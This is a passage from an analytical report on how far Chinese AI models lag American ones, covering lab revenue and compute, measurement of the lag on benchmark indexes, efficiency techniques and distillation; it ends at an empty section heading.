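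Lambert argues that open models also cut closed labs' profit margins, which leaves those labs less to reinvest and lowers their valuations. He does not think this will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies.

### Income that pays for compute

American labs still have far higher incomes. NDTV Profit gives these annualised figures, for the middle of 2026 in the American cases and August in the Chinese ones:

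| Company | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion |
| Moonshot | over $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The two American companies together earned about 31 times as much as the three Chinese ones. The gap is about tenfold, as noted earlier, when the comparison covers China's six leading firms. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts their income from consumer apps, access to models, licensing fees and other sources.

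The Chinese start-ups are growing faster, though from a very low base. Another Fortune article (2026) reports that Z.ai's revenue was $106 million in 2025 and that its annualised revenue in August was 15 times that. Epoch AI (2026) calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August, from $30 billion to $105 billion. Their growth had already accelerated, with combined revenue tripling in 2024 and rising more than fourfold in 2025.

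At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 GPUs for a year. But customers do not pay for all of a lab's compute. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's projections for 2025, which the company considered optimistic, of $4.5 billion in revenue and a $5.2 billion operating loss. These figures imply about $9.7 billion in spending, of which customers would cover less than half. Investors would have to cover the rest, so revenue matters partly because it helps a lab raise money from them for more chips.

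A good model can attract investors before it earns much. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May, when its annualised revenue was probably no higher than June's $300 million. Z.ai's market value at times exceeded $127 billion in the first half of July, more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue. Its shares then fell 40% in two days when K3 came out. Chinese labs can therefore raise money without first matching American labs' sales, but they have more difficulty buying chips with it.

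Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Lambert suggests that because demand for AI grew later in China, Chinese labs could use a larger share of their compute for training. Suppose an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, while a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses 2. The American lab has ten times as much compute overall but only five times as much for research, 40 units against 8. If the Chinese lab's next model is so popular that serving customers takes 6 units, the research ratio rises to ten. The model's success helps the lab's later research only if the lab uses the extra income to buy more chips.

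Lambert warns that outsiders know very little about how labs divide their compute, so his explanation is a conjecture. It would help explain why Chinese models trail by only months despite the large difference in income. Copying from the leaders is another explanation, and both could be true.

Income is the best-measured way that deployment could strengthen a leader. It would widen the leader's advantage in capability, not just market share, if the leader spent the money on research and larger training runs. Anthropic spends far more on compute than MiniMax and Z.ai, which suggests that it invests its income this way. Nobody outside the labs can say how much of the later improvement in its models came from customer revenue.

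### What use teaches the developer

Customers also supply tasks. When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the developer can save the request, the original code and the result of the customer's tests, and turn them into a new RL task that already has a scorer. Usage is especially valuable for work that is hard to simulate, because it includes the incomplete instructions and strange software that test designers tend to leave out.

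Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* summarises Lambert's argument that closed labs have an advantage because they run their own coding agents and office tools, and can keep improving their models based on how people use them. Developers of open models have much less access to this usage data. Lambert finds closed models more reliable in practice and better at unusual cases, even where open models do equally well on benchmarks, and he expects this difference to grow.

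Customer usage has guided Moonshot AI's decisions about price and speed. The company told developers that coding was one of the main uses of its API, and that coding customers sent a lot of input and cared greatly about speed. It cut input prices by up to 75% and offered models that write up to 100 tokens per second. These changes do not show whether usage also made the model more capable.

If another company hosts the model, that company sees the requests. Data access in the talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google therefore matters for more than privacy, because Moonshot could gain millions of users on their clouds and learn almost nothing from them. The same problem arises with Cursor's customers, who work in Cursor's product rather than Moonshot's. Open weights thus partly relieve the chip shortage but can deprive the developer of its best source of new tasks.

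In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly sending some of its users' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as its own. Anthropic said it believed Moonshot had used those answers for training. Moonshot had not responded publicly when NDTV Profit reported the accusation. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot trained on its own customers' tasks paired with a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic's chips handled some of those customers' requests.

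Useful data grows more slowly than the number of users, because many users ask for similar things and a model learns little from problems it already solves reliably. A lab with a tenth of the users may therefore see most common tasks and miss mainly the rare ones. Lambert's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how much better a model becomes with ten times as much usage data. If he is right, the lead in capability would widen first in long, messy tasks. Benchmarks measure these poorly, so Chinese models could keep pace on a benchmark index while falling behind in such work.

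### Models that speed up research

A lab can also use its models to develop their successors, by having them write code, run experiments and analyse results. If the lab with the hypothetical fleet gave a tenth of it to its researchers, they could keep about 1,050 agents working around the clock. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run about 105 with the same share of its fleet. Epoch AI thought the gains from using models this way were perhaps noticeable by April, but this was a judgement rather than a measurement.

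The share of work that agents do is a poor guide to how much faster research becomes. Let s be the share that agents take over and k the number of times faster they do it, with everything else unchanged. Then:

**speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)**

With agents that work five times as fast as people, the results are:

| Share of the work done by agents | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25-fold |
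| 50% | 1.7-fold |
| 90% | 3.6-fold |

To double the pace, these agents would have to take over 62.5% of the work. If half the time goes on waiting for experiments that agents cannot shorten, the speed-up never reaches twofold, however fast the agents are or however many the lab runs. Experiments also need chips, so agents that propose more experiments increase competition for the same chips. For these reasons, and because later improvements may be harder to find, a better model does not necessarily make the next improvement come sooner.

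Better methods accounted for a factor of three in the 15-fold annual growth, so a 1.25-fold speed-up in work on methods would raise the leader's growth to nearly 20-fold a year. The earlier lag formula implies that a follower still growing 15-fold a year would then fall about one month further behind each year, or six months with a 3.6-fold speed-up.

These examples assume the follower has no agents of its own and cannot copy the leader's new methods, so the real effect would be smaller. But this feedback improves capability directly, even if the leader sells nothing. A lab could keep its strongest model for internal research, which would also prevent rivals from training on that model's answers, but it would lose the income and usage data from a public release.

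## How quickly Chinese reasoning models caught up

If RL, long reasoning and deployment all favour companies with more chips, Chinese models should have fallen further behind American ones since 2024. Published estimates of the lag range from a few weeks to a year, partly because analysts calculate it in different ways, so they aren't enough on their own to tell whether this has happened.

### Measuring a lag

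The lags given so far are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level. scaling01 contrasts them with a forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's present score. This lag is a forecast until the follower reaches that score.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much the method matters. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives R1 139.7 points. OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out with the preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, has 136.6, and the full o1, released on 17 December, has 142.7. The American frontier therefore passed R1's level somewhere between those two dates. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI's scores allow at least five answers:

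| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Count from o1, the first American model above R1 | 1.1 months |
| Count from o1-mini, the last record-holder below R1 | 4.3 months |
| Draw a straight line between o1-mini and o1 | 2.7 months |
| Use Epoch AI's trend line for frontier reasoning models | 2.2 months |
| Forward-looking: wait for a Chinese model to reach o1's score | 7.2 months |

scaling01 prefers trend lines, because the accident of which model came out in which week affects them less. Their weakness is that they smooth over sudden changes. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months for the Chinese lag since 2023 is close to the longer of R1's two adjacent-model readings.

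All the backward-looking figures measure the lag at R1's launch, when it was shortest. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Counted from o1, the Chinese lag had grown from 1.1 months to 5.3 by 28 May 2025, when DeepSeek released an updated R1. An average over time is therefore fairer than a launch-day figure.

Release dates can also differ from the dates when companies finish their models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to match o3's ECI score, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, arrived 9.4 months after the release and 13.2 months after the announcement. Outsiders rarely know when a Chinese or American company finished a model, so most estimates use release dates for both countries.

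### R1 against o1

R1 matched o1 on the kind of problem that early RL targeted, but not in general. It solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME exam, compared with the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1 in September. Each company tested its own model. Taboga judges R1 broadly level with o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. On the broader ECI, R1 scored three points lower than o1, and the two models' 90% intervals do not quite overlap.

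Epoch AI estimates that o1's training took ten times as much compute as R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That ratio depends on OpenAI having started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in the later stages of training.

The ratio of training compute may have been larger by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and, speculatively, that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25, or 16 times as much. K2 Thinking scored six points higher than R1 with about the same training compute, so better methods had raised the score without a larger training run. It still scored four points below GPT-5, which was released three months earlier.

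### Matches since R1

In the spring of 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI put the model roughly eight months behind the leading American models, at about the level of GPT-5. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in the other areas.

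The table below shows this result alongside R1's on the AIME. The other rows use Epoch AI's ECI, and each shows the first Chinese model to reach an American record-holder's score.

| Chinese model | American model it matched | Test | Scores | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | AIME 2024, each developer's own test | 79.8% and 74% | 1.1 |
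| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | o1-mini (September 2024) | ECI | 139.7 and 136.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | o1 (December 2024) | ECI | 144.8 and 142.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | ECI | 144.8 and 144.6 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | o3 (April 2025) | ECI | 148.2 and 147.1 | 9.4 |
| GLM-5.1 (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | ECI | 150.9 and 150.0 | 8.0 |
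| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | CAISI's tests | about level | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | ECI | 153.6 and 153.1 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | ECI | 157.3 and 156.2 | 5.3 |

Chinese developers took longest to match o3 and GPT-5, and have matched later models somewhat faster. The Chinese models came from four companies, so the result does not depend on one unusually good lab.

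DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then 11 and 7 weeks old. That implied a lag of about two months, but CAISI estimated eight from its private tests. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda, but Epoch AI independently scored V4 Pro at 149.2 on its index, just below GPT-5. The eight-month estimate applies only to V4 Pro, not to Chinese models in general. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0 on the same index.

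CAISI also reported that the gap between the two countries was widening, while The Decoder points out that Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding fairly steady. A few months later, Kimi K3 made the difference between the indexes' estimates much larger.

### Kimi K3, weeks or months behind

American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a lag of six to 12 months, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk with the title "China has caught up in frontier AI". K3's position depended on the test:

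| Measure | K3's position | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend | First | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends | | 2.9 months |
| ECI | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | Over 7 months |

Code Arena rates models by asking people which of two models' web pages they prefer. The Decoder reports ratings of 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, K3 would win about 57% of direct comparisons. The Decoder also reports that K3 solved only about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest tier, while some American models solved close to 90%.

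scaling01 calculated the lags on the Artificial Analysis index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is strong at both. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Moonshot's own selection leaned the same way. Of its 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested long inputs, cybersecurity, biology or difficult research mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

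The ECI doesn't weight benchmarks by hand. Epoch AI's statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope (a), a small difference in capability changes the score a lot. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores together, so a hard benchmark such as FrontierMath can separate frontier models much more than an easy one that they all nearly complete.

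Epoch AI had published only some of K3's results when scaling01 used them to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5. Epoch AI's figure on 1 September was 157.3. The lag hardly changed, because Epoch AI had also raised its scores for American models, including Fable 5's by about 2.5 points. K3 was 4.9 months behind the American models based on a straight line between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.1 months behind based on Epoch AI's fitted trend. The 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which implies a lag of roughly four to seven months even if the American scores are exact. The 1.5 months that scaling01 found on the Artificial Analysis index is well below that range.

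The forecast also depends on the index. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index, but never on the ECI. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so on that measure K3 continued steady progress rather than marking a sudden catch-up.

The ECI is a better guide than the Arena result to whether compute gives a general lead in capability, since it covers more kinds of work and accounts for difficulty. The Arena result matters more to a company choosing a model to build web pages.

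### Why 3% can mean five months

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reported that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March and concluded that it had "effectively closed". The two series conflict unless the organisations were measuring different things, because an American lead of 2.7% in March can hardly have been 9% in May and then a record low of 3% in the autumn.

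When K3 was released, the American record on the ECI was Fable 5's 162.5 points. K3 scored 5.2 points (3.2%) lower and was about five months behind.

The percentage means little because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it subtracted 100 from every score, no model would be better or worse, but K3's gap would be 8% instead of 3%. Arena ratings have the same problem. K3's lead over Fable 5 in Code Arena was also about 3%, even though it corresponds to winning 57% of the votes.

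Ordinary test scores have a true zero, but they compress differences near the top. Under Epoch AI's formula, moving from 90% to 93% takes more than three times as large a gain in capability as moving from 50% to 53%. Two models' scores can therefore get closer simply because both are nearing 100%.

Converting a gap into months requires the speed of the frontier:

**lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year**

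The ECI has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a gap of 5.2 points equals 4.5 months of progress. At the pace of models without reasoning, 6 points a year, the same gap would equal more than ten months. Bloomberg's 3% can't be converted into months without the underlying scores, because a percentage doesn't show how fast models are improving.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. A gap of two to three months fits R1 at its release but is shorter than any ECI estimate of the gap for 2026.

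### Readings from the autumn of 2026

Most estimates from late 2026 put China's lag behind the US at around six months or more. 80,000 Hours says that China's best models do about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

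Two other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The institute's range overlaps with Epoch AI's, which covers only cybersecurity, so together they are weak evidence of any change over the year.

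Epoch AI notes that the gap between open and closed models closely resembles the gap between Chinese and US models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open. The two gaps can differ, though. Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B reached an ECI of 129.0 in July 2024, two months before any Chinese model did, and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are not open.

The American frontier also moved unusually fast that autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, gives 168 for that week, with 174 as the upper end of its 90% interval. The trend rises 14 points a year, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it.

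A jump like this affects the forward-looking lag first. From R1 to K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. If it continued at that pace from K3's 157, a Chinese model would reach Fable 5.2's record of 174 in December 2027, some 13 months after Epoch AI reported it. The backward-looking lag could stay at six months for much of that time, because it depends on when American models passed the Chinese level, not on how far they have gone since. In July, scaling01 made a similar forecast for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched for selected users on 7 April with an estimated ECI of 161. The national trend lines implied that a Chinese model would match it in March 2027, 11 months after that launch. Trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone implied a match in late December 2026, less than nine months after the launch.

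Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, argues that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, and that many people in Washington are still reacting to the shock of R1. She thinks China's strengths in areas such as electricity, talent and open models make observers expect a lead in capability that the tests do not show. Her view fits the evidence for general capability, though K3's Arena result is an exception in one kind of work.

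### Before and after o1

The table below shows the average lag in each period, measured the same way throughout so that we can see whether it has widened. The lag on a given day is the time since the first American model scored at least as high on Epoch AI's index as the best Chinese model as of that day.

| Period | Average lag |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to o1's preview in September | 14 months |
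| From Qwen2.5-72B (19 September 2024) to R1 | 4.4 months |
| From R1 (20 January 2025) to the end of the year | 5.0 months |
| January to August 2026 | 6.3 months |

The first figure is very sensitive to small differences in score. Just before o1's release, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, with 125.3 points. No Chinese model had reached the 126.2 that GPT-4 scored in March 2023, so the lag was 18 months. But the top American score had barely risen between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 almost a year later. If Qwen2-72B had scored one point more, the lag would have been 6.4 months. The 90% interval for Qwen2-72B's score is seven points wide, so Epoch AI's data can't show which lag is right.

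A week after OpenAI previewed o1, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model that was only three months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much of the narrowing of the gap that people associate with R1 had therefore happened before any Chinese lab released a competitive reasoning model.

From 2025 to 2026, the average lag grew by a little over a month. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows a larger rise, from 5.4 months to 7.6. On that trend, the lag when each new leading Chinese model was released rose from 2 months for R1 to 6 for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and 8 for Qwen 3.6 Plus in March 2026, then fell to 5 for K3. An error of about 1.5 points in all the Chinese scores could produce the smaller increase but not the larger one.

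The table ends in August because later Chinese models, including K3.1 Pro, came out after Epoch AI took its data. The lag on 11 November would have been 8.2 months if none of them had passed K3 by then, and shorter if one had. 80,000 Hours reports a lag of six and a half months, which would be close to the average for the first eight months of 2026.

These numbers partly support Amodei's prediction that catching up would become harder once RL was expensive. No Chinese model since R1 has come as close to the American frontier on the ECI, whether the lag is measured against the trend line or from the first American model above it. SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% in late 2026. If that change had made compute decisive, the lag should have grown by much more than one or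 two months, unless something else, possibly distillation, helped the followers at the same time.

If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as the earlier formula assumes, a lag of 5.0 months corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 3.1, and a lag of 6.3 months to a ratio of 4.1. By this estimate, the American advantage in effective compute grew by about a third but remained far smaller than the 16-fold advantage in hardware.

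### Unreleased models and training for the test

At a conference in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai argued that public comparisons could hide a widening gap. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying the United States "has many models that they have not released to the public". Researchers from leading Chinese companies at the same conference estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese firm would overtake OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years.

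Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much unreleased models affect the lag. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February, according to scaling01. The first public model with a similar score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 58 days later. Counting from internal access rather than public release would have added about two months to the Chinese lag at that level of capability. It makes little difference for K3, which scored lower and came 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro's release and 4.7 months after Anthropic's employees got access to Mythos.

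But a constant release delay would shift every measurement of the gap by the same amount, so it would not create a trend. Holding models back was not new, since OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared and released it almost three months after. Unreleased models would conceal a widening gap only if American companies' delays had grown relative to those of Chinese companies. scaling01 thinks they have, because of legal uncertainty over models with dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and adds that more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for another month. Both are guesses, and nobody has a comparable list of internal dates for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

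Training aimed at benchmarks can also make a follower look closer than it is. thezvi thinks K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro likewise did worse on private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, and suggests that the index's tests are visible and easy to target with RL. scaling01's trend lines for the ECI showed no such catching up.

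K3's best results do not all fit this explanation. AA-Briefcase, the office-work test, uses only private tasks, and *Kimi K3* reports a rating of 1,543 there, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. Moonshot could not have trained on those tasks, but it could have trained on similar ones, which would make K3 better at office work in general and leave it weak in areas Moonshot had neglected, such as the mathematics tested in FrontierMath. An index that omits the neglected areas will then understate the lag, even if the developer never trained on test questions.

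## How labs with less compute catch up

Under the earlier formula, the lags measured in 2026 imply that American labs had about four times as much effective compute as Chinese ones. The United States has about 16 times as much hardware, so something other than hardware narrows the gap by a factor of four. Epoch AI considers three explanations in its April 2026 analysis of labs with little compute. Such a lab can invent more efficient methods, reproduce methods that a leading lab invented, or train on the output of a leading lab's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

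### Getting more from each chip

DeepSeek's V3, the December 2024 model from which the company built R1, combined several ways of saving compute. One was a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model the same size. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model could perform as well with fewer than 671 billion parameters.

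DeepSeek also did most of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. Its chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. Rounding errors can spoil a training run at this precision, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek said at the time, as well as salaries and the RL that later produced R1. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the range Denain and Wu found at three other labs, all of that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. American security agencies say the $5.6 million also omits the cost of data that DeepSeek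 took from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. In about three quarters of K3's layers, Moonshot also replaced the growing key-value cache with a fixed-size record of earlier text. Each new token updates this record, and older information gradually fades. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the record as a 128 by 128 matrix. An ordinary cache of the same width would store as many numbers after 64 tokens and keep growing, while K3's matrix stays the same size even after a million tokens.

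A fixed record can't preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention in the other layers. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), the released model has 69 layers with a fixed record and 24 with a growing cache. On very long texts, K3 therefore stores about a quarter of what it would if every layer kept a cache.

*Kimi K3* adds that Moonshot used 4-bit parameters from fine-tuning onwards, so that the model learned to work despite coarse rounding. Chips can read 4-bit parameters from memory in half the time of 8-bit ones, which makes both RL rollouts and answers to customers cheaper. But the chips still have to hold all 896 experts, and Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 chips. Using many experts saves arithmetic but increases the need for memory and fast links, which China also finds hard to make.

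According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 that Moonshot claims for K3 measures how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. K2 came out in July 2025, a year before K3. If the threefold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023 still holds, Moonshot needed a gain of about this size just to keep up with other labs.

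### Who invents faster

A shortage of chips could still help a lab invent efficient methods sooner. Epoch AI notes that a shortage encourages researchers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute. A leading lab would lose more if such an idea failed, because its training runs are many times larger.

However, Epoch AI thinks the leading labs probably innovate faster. Finding out whether an idea works at scale takes compute, so they can test more ideas. They also pay junior research scientists more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, or about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. And OpenAI and Google developed the modern language model, the scaling laws that predict how models improve with compute, and reasoning models.

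Publication also weakens any advantage the followers gain. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and builds on its methods for routing tokens to experts. Chinese labs can improve on each other's work, but OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, and they reveal much less about their own methods.

A shortage of compute can also slow a lab down. DeepSeek tried to train its V4 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed the release, according to Lawfare. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by Lawfare says V4 lacks image input because DeepSeek had limited compute and cash.

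### Cheaper reinforcement learning

DeepSeek developed one of the best-known techniques for making RL more efficient. Earlier RL methods for language models usually trained a second network, called a value model, alongside the main one. The value model predicts how much reward an attempt will earn, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that do better than predicted. The value model is often as large as the main model, so training it adds about 6N FLOP per token to the usual 8N, where N is the number of parameters.

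DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops the value model. Instead, it compares each rollout's reward with the average for several rollouts of the same task. By this count, GRPO saves about 43% of the arithmetic and all the memory that the value model would occupy. It reduces training time by a smaller share, because generating the rollouts takes up most of each step. It also gives every token in a rollout the same credit, which is a serious drawback when an agent makes one mistake in a long and otherwise successful run.

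GRPO did not stay a Chinese advantage. Many labs adopted it after DeepSeek published it, and Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe then outperformed it.

Moonshot has since worked on reducing the compute needed for long agent runs. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it can save the state of a sandbox in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, which lets it pause an agent's rollout and continue it later instead of starting again. K3's fixed-size records also reduce the compute needed to generate long rollouts. Late in development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on low-level GPU code. Labs with better models and more chips can automate the same work, though, so this probably doesn't favour Moonshot.

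### Copying a method without the model

When OpenAI announced o1, other labs learned that large-scale RL on reasoning worked. They could then skip many of the approaches that OpenAI had presumably tried and abandoned.

Epoch AI compares this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. An academic team produced a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, when only broad details of AlphaFold 2's design were public. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half as much training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

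In principle, a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could make up the whole difference by copying methods instead of searching for them. In 2024, OpenAI used 9.6% of its research compute for the final training runs of released models. If the smaller lab could skip exploration altogether and put all its compute into final training, it would use slightly more for that purpose than OpenAI did.

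MiniMax and Z.ai are far from doing this, since most of their research compute still goes to experiments and other development work. If a lab had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and spent 22.6% of it on final runs, as MiniMax does, those runs would be about a quarter the size of OpenAI's. At Z.ai's 12.3%, they would be about an eighth. Some of the two companies' experiments may have led to original discoveries, but even a lab that already knows a method works needs experiments to find settings that suit its model, data and chips. It then has to do the training, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve.

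Leading labs also copy methods from other labs. An Epoch AI author heard, but could not confirm, that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Researchers also move both to and from the leading labs. Epoch AI doubts that copying methods helps followers enough to make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, the follower copies what a model does instead of how its developer trained it. The follower gives a strong model, the teacher, a large set of tasks and collects its answers, along with its reasoning traces if they are available. It discards answers that fail a check and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest one token at a time. This is the same kind of training as pretraining, but on a small, carefully chosen set of text.

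DeepSeek did this openly with R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as the students. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
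| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH but only about a third of R1's score on the harder AIME. It also did badly on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher matched it on a broad range of tasks.

DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, to distill R1 into Qwen models. One pass through those examples with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 540 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their arithmetic speed. At $2 an hour, that costs $1,100. The RL run for R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours. This comparison makes distillation look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out Qwen's pretraining, on which Alibaba had already spent thousands of times as much compute as the distillation took.

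Collecting the data can cost more than training on it. Four billion output tokens would have cost about $9,000 at R1's list price and $240,000 at o1's. Even the higher figure is small for a company that raises billions of dollars.

Epoch AI found only rough evidence of how much compute distillation saves across many kinds of task. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models it distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time, a small gap given the likely difference in size. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, so the preference rate may overstate their ability.

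Training on a teacher's traces has another weakness in agent tasks. A student that learns only from successful traces gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and it will probably make one in an 80-step task. RL lets the student practise recovering from its own errors. Epoch AI cites Nathan Lambert's view that good reasoning across many environments usually requires large-scale RL. A lab that is catching up therefore still needs sandboxes, scorers and chips for its own rollouts.

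### The accusations of 2026

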